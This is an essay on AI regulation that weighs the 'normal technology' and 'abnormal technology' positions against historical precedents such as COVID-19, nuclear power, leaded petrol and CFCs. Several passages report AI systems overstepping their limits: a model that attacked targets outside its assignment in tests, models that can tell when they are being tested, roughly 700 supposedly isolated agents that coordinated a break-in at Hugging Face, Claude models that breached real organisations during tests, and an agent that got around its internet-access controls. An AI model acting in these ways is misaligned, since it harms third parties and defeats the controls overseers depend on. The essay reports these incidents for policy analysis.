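Both sides of the AI debate use history as evidence, sometimes the same episode. In the most detailed published exchange, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to start improving itself within two to ten years, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

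### Resilience before restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow change from AI because factories, offices and laws have to adapt to a new technology. Electricity did not noticeably raise productivity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. If AI spreads at that pace, people will have time to find and repair most of the harm it does. They therefore want governments to concentrate on resilience. They reject "nonproliferation", meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences for developers and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

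They also reject calculations like the one behind the threshold p*. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count, and experts' guesses differ by orders of magnitude. The benefits lost to a restriction are just as hard to measure. They prefer policies that help whichever forecast is right, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also propose making capable models widely available so that defenders can use them, but admit that this might make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

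In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan respond to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" government action. They list three features of an extraordinary intervention. It restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet. It burdens people who would not cause the harm themselves, such as a company whose product criminals might misuse. And it bypasses normal government procedures, for instance through an emergency order. They argue that the more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

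The marks measure how much an intervention demands of a society, but they are a poor guide to whether it is a mistake. England's first lockdown confined millions of healthy people under rules that Parliament had not yet debated, and the UK inquiry concluded that it came a week too late. An ordinary court imposed the Philippine ban on Golden Rice after a hearing, yet the ban is much harder to defend than the lockdown.

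Kapoor and Narayanan cite several precedents. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. Even partial enforcement was possible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. The American government also tried to restrict encryption software with export controls, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet.

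Encryption is the best of these precedents for opponents of strict AI regulation. Courts and the executive eventually rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping, so the harm the restrictions would have done is easy to see. The bomb-information bill is weaker evidence, because legislators narrowed it before passing it so that it covered only people who knowingly help a crime. Nonproliferation may even count against the opponents' argument. It was very expensive, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons eight decades after the first bomb, and few people would call the effort an overreaction.

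### The sceptics of March 2020

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor most about whether AI will soon start to improve itself. It also rejects their category of "speculative" risks, which may turn out to be zero once people know more. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, in this category. They leave out nuclear war because more observation is unlikely to settle whether it will happen.

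The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates of the chance of nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war.

The AI Futures Project's main historical example is COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps. "Growthers" extrapolated the spread of the virus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" thought the worst outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly. Cowen noted that base-rate thinking often beats expert opinion. He was not sure which camp was right, but he was becoming more worried. Britain locked down 20 days later. The project thinks people who set aside speculative AI risks are repeating the base-raters' mistake.

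The paper anticipates the objection that it picks one alarm that came true and ignores others that did not, such as the panic over Halley's Comet in 1910. It argues that people need not believe every alarm, but should weigh risks and benefits with the best tools they have and not treat an uncertain danger as if it were certainly absent.

The 1976 swine flu is a harder test than the comet because experts then feared a pandemic that never came. Investigators found no swine flu spreading outside Fort Dix, whereas by early March 2020 the new coronavirus was spreading in several countries. The COVID-19 example therefore supports reacting quickly to measured growth, but gives less support to acting on a danger that nobody has yet observed. The argument about AI involves both. Researchers can measure how fast AI systems are improving, but people still disagree about whether a capable system would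 lead to catastrophe.

The AI Futures Project also regrets the loss of nuclear power. It wishes that earlier generations had expanded it, or "at least not sabotaged the nuclear power that we had", since rebuilding the industry could now take decades. The group wants more caution about AI, but it accepts the best-known example of overcaution and uses it to argue for preparing early. "Sabotaged" fits the German closures better than the American slowdown, which had a lot to do with interest rates and weak demand.

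In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) responds to an earlier version of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. He points out that governments have often regulated risks they could not quantify, such as those from climate change, pandemics and genetic modification. When a catastrophe is more than a trivial possibility, he recommends "maximin", choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

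Genetic modification is an awkward example for the maximin argument, because it is the case where regulators most clearly kept restricting a technology after the evidence had turned against them. Maximin also depends on whose worst outcome counts. The worst result of banning GM crops for a European consumer in 1998 was slightly more expensive food, while the worst result of refusing GM maize for Zambia in 2002 was famine.

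### Learning from use

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who favours light regulation, argues in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) that precaution prevents the trial and error that makes products cheaper and safer. He quotes the writer J. Storrs Hall's claim that regulation "clobbered the learning curve" in nuclear power. But American reactors became more expensive as builders gained experience, and dozens of utilities each managed their own one-off projects, as they would have done without regulation.

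Thierer has a stronger case when he says that rules stay in force after the reasons for them have gone. He cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 68% of American federal regulations had never been updated. Some presumably did not need updating, but the figure supports writing review dates into new rules. He accepts strict precaution for some catastrophic or irreversible harms, including those from autonomous weapons, so his disagreement with the AI Futures Project is partly over whether advanced AI poses harms of that kind.

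The economist Joshua Gans tries to work out when early adoption teaches regulators more than waiting does. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024), a government chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. Full adoption brings a benefit b per period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. The government initially believes AI is harmful with probability μ, and it discounts second-period results by a factor δ, slightly below 1. It can detect harm only when AI is in use, and wider use makes detection more likely.

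If the government could learn nothing, it should adopt AI when μ is below b/d. If it can learn and can also reverse the adoption, it stops after one period when AI proves harmful, so adopting is worth

(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b

This is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his own expression for the value gives a plus.) If adoption is irreversible, the government should adopt fully only when μ is below b/((1 + δ)d − δb). The table uses b = 1, d = 4 and δ = 0.9.

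| Assumption | Highest chance of harm that justifies full adoption |
|---|---|
| The government learns nothing | 25% |
| Use always reveals the harm, and adoption is reversible | 39% |
| Use always reveals the harm, but adoption is irreversible | 15% |
| Use reveals the harm one time in ten, and adoption is reversible | 26% |

In the irreversible case, a limited trial can still make sense when the chance of harm is above 15%. At 25%, the government should adopt AI at half scale.

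Gans assumes that full use always reveals the harm. The last row relaxes that assumption, and most of the gain from learning disappears. Leaded petrol was a similar case, since regulators learned very little from decades of use. Thierer's argument has the same gap, since trial and error works only if somebody notices the errors.

Gans also considers harms that researchers can find in a laboratory. Early adoption provides no extra information about them, and if it is irreversible, the government should be slower to adopt. Some AI harms do appear in tests. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports on pre-release trials of OpenAI's newest model with its cyber safeguards switched off. In simulations, the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked to, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. Laboratory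 tests may understate the danger, though, because models can often detect that they are being tested. Gans, however, mostly has ordinary harms in mind, such as job losses and misinformation.

### Calls for evidence, early windows and backlash

Part of the case for early rules on AI comes from the history of industries that asked for more proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) prints three undated statements and asks readers to guess their subjects. One is from a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress about tobacco, one from a 1990 paper against climate action, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing a California AI safety bill. The three are hard to tell apart, which shows how easily anyone can argue for waiting for more evidence, but not that the argument is wrong in the case of AI. The committee that cleared leaded petrol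 in 1926 also asked for more research, with good reason.

More usefully, they distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how developers do it, for instance by making them register large models, report incidents or admit outside assessors. Weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to adopt reporting rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. The history of leaded petrol supports this, because the clearest mistake after 1926 was leaving the monitoring to the seller.

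Casper and colleagues call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is probably true of registration alone. But process rules can grow, as the checking of work on American reactors did.

After Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws lessons from tobacco, the energy industry's early knowledge of climate change, and internet security. Researchers had warned about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program to count the machines on the internet. It spread out of his control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Officials prosecuted Morris but did not fix the underlying weaknesses, which became much harder to remove once the network was commercial. The group concludes that early opportunities to build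 in safety do not last, but adds that it is not equating AI companies' motives with those of tobacco or oil companies.

Kapoor and Narayanan use the same history to support resilience. Governments did not restrict access to the internet, and defenders gradually caught up through better browsers, faster patches and rewards for people who report flaws. They concede that the transition was painful and that earlier government help might have reduced the harm. Nobody in the exchange estimates how much useful activity a more secure but more tightly controlled early internet would have prevented. The California group estimates consumers' losses at 0.9–4.1% of GDP a year, but it also describes the cost to the United States as "millions of dollars annually", although even 0.9% of American GDP is more than $200 billion.

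A 2025 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and national security, argues that underreaction can cause overreaction. On this view, one AI disaster could turn the public against the whole technology, as nuclear accidents did, so light oversight now protects the industry as well as the public. The article links Three Mile Island to a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. That figure is a doubtful measure of the accident's effect, because American utilities had already made 40% of their cancellations by then. The sharp drop in construction after Chernobyl, especially in democracies, is better evidence.

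The first serious AI incidents have not yet produced a backlash of that kind in Washington. After a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, a senator opened an investigation, and in September President Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). But the break-in did far less damage than a reactor accident, so it is a weak test of whether an AI disaster would cause such a backlash.

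### How well the comparisons fit AI

The July break-in and the pauses that followed are the best evidence so far on how closely AI resembles the earlier cases. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation research group METR, reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

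**Speed of harm.** AI capabilities are changing faster than regulators usually work. According to the California group, OpenAI rated its models' cybersecurity risk as medium in February 2025. Eighteen months later, *Path to Astra* (2026) put GPT-6 Astra in the company's highest category, critical. The EPA took 22 months to turn its first proposal on leaded petrol into an order, and then spent more than two years in court. In speed, AI is closer to a pandemic than to lead or CFCs, though the ratings are OpenAI's own and measure capability rather than harm. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that adoption is slow offers little reassurance here, since they accept that an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt AI.

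**Detectability.** Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports a slower discovery at Anthropic, another leading AI company, which disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into real organisations during tests going back to April. Both discoveries were quick compared with lead. The gradual harms that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about, such as a loss of trust between people, would be more like lead, because each person might lose only a little and, once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers would have no unexposed group to compare them with.

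**Reversibility.** Whether a company can reverse a release depends on how it releases the model. If the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw it within hours, much as regulators paused a vaccine. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. In Gans's terms, a hosted model belongs in the reversible row of the table and an open-weight model in the irreversible one, so the evidence that justifies one release may not justify the other.

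Pauses in AI training have so far been easy to reverse. In August OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks, and it restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. On 20 September an agent in a training run got around the controls on its internet access, and OpenAI paused training again, more broadly, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). These pauses were far shorter than the restrictions on reactors or GM crops, and the losses from them were probably small, so they provide little evidence about the losses from a legal moratorium lasting years.

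**Substitutes.** If one company pauses, its customers can switch to a rival's model. Society then loses little from the pause, but also gains little if the rival is no safer. Restricting a particular use may work better. American regulators banned most CFC sprays years before they restricted CFCs in refrigerators, and OpenAI similarly sells Astra to the public but blocks advanced hacking requests. But Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a blocked capability may soon be available elsewhere.

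Limits on CFCs were easier to enforce because a few companies made most of the world's supply and scientists could check compliance by measuring the air. Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, too, but no instrument can detect a hidden training run from a distance. The California group cites an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models grows about fourfold a year, which makes the largest projects easier to spot. It also notes that the computing power needed for a given level of performance is falling.

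If a dangerous capability takes 100 units of computing power today and the requirement halves every year, a licensing rule for every training run above 10 units would cover it for a little over three years. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that such a rule would erode, but three years could be worth having if people used them to prepare.

No outside body enforces the companies' pauses. The closest comparison is the Ethyl company's voluntary, nonbinding suspension of sales in 1925. OpenAI says it will resume training when it is confident that it has additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It does not need a regulator's approval to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, which could prevent a repeat of what happened after 1926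 if the evaluators are independent and can publish their findings.

International agreement is also at an early stage. In September 2026 the United States and China announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer also committed governments to talks but set no limits, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. But the ozone negotiators had an agreed measure of the damage and substitutes within reach, which AI negotiators lack.

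### Whether governments will pay for resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan's policy depends on governments preparing for threats, which they have mostly failed to do for pandemics. Governments spent little on preparedness before COVID-19, Britain planned for the wrong virus, and the United States has since cancelled some of its vaccine projects.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments are "massively underinvesting" in preventing pandemics and other large risks, and hope that worry about AI will add urgency. In their later essay they call governments' record on resilience "underwhelming". They say this is because resilience needs laws, budgets and cooperation among many agencies, while an executive order restricting a few companies needs only one decision. They conclude that the United States should get better at ordinary policymaking.

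Resilience may be the right long-term aim, but a comparison of policies should use the resilience that governments are likely to build. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI hazard has an expected loss of 100. Resilience would cost 10 and prevent 70 of that loss, a net gain of 60. Restriction would cost 15 and prevent 40, a net gain of 25. If governments fund resilience only one time in four, and spend nothing otherwise, its expected gain is 15, which is less than restriction's. Resilience is the better policy only if the chance that governments fund it is above 25/60, or about 42%.

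The case for restriction has the same weakness, because a licensing system also needs competent officials and lasting political support. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", so restriction there looks no more dependable than resilience. Some resilience measures cost the government little, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which the AI Futures Project also supports. The project counts Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies".

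The two policies also depend on each other more than the exchange suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if restriction gains only a few months, the urgent task is to prepare for when it fails. Most of the estimated benefit of Glennerster and colleagues' pandemic vaccine programme comes from delivering doses about seven months sooner, which is possible only because the factories would already exist. A pause in AI development would likewise do little good unless hospitals, power companies and small government agencies used the time to repair their systems.

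### A risk with no precedent

None of the five cases involved a threat to humanity's survival. The worst plausible pandemic, the collapse of the ozone layer and a reactor accident would all have left survivors who could change the rules. No one would be left to record a technology that killed everyone, so the absence of such a case from history is weak evidence of how likely one is.

Tokson thinks history can still help if the problem is split into parts. He suggests estimating the chance that people build an AI more capable than themselves, the chance that its goals conflict with theirs, and the chance that it then displaces them, and multiplying the three to get an overall estimate. He would base the first on how AI has overtaken people at particular tasks, the second on existing systems that have misbehaved, and the third on species that died out after humans or other invaders arrived.

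Multiplying the three chances also multiplies their errors. If the chances were 50%, 30% and 20%, the product would be 3%. If each could be half or double that, the product would lie anywhere from about 0.4% to 24%. This sixty-fourfold range is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor complain about. Such uncertainty does not mean that the risk is zero or that a regulator can ignore it.

The loss is as uncertain as the probability. At the $1.3 million per death that Glennerster and colleagues use, the deaths of 8 billion people would be a loss of about $10,400 trillion. If a restriction cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and removed the danger completely, the threshold would be 100/(100 + 10,400), or about 1%. If it removed only a tenth of the danger, the threshold would be 100/(100 + 1,040), or about 9%. Also counting the people who would never be born brings the threshold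 close to zero. Whether to count them is a moral question, and the historical cases have no bearing on it.
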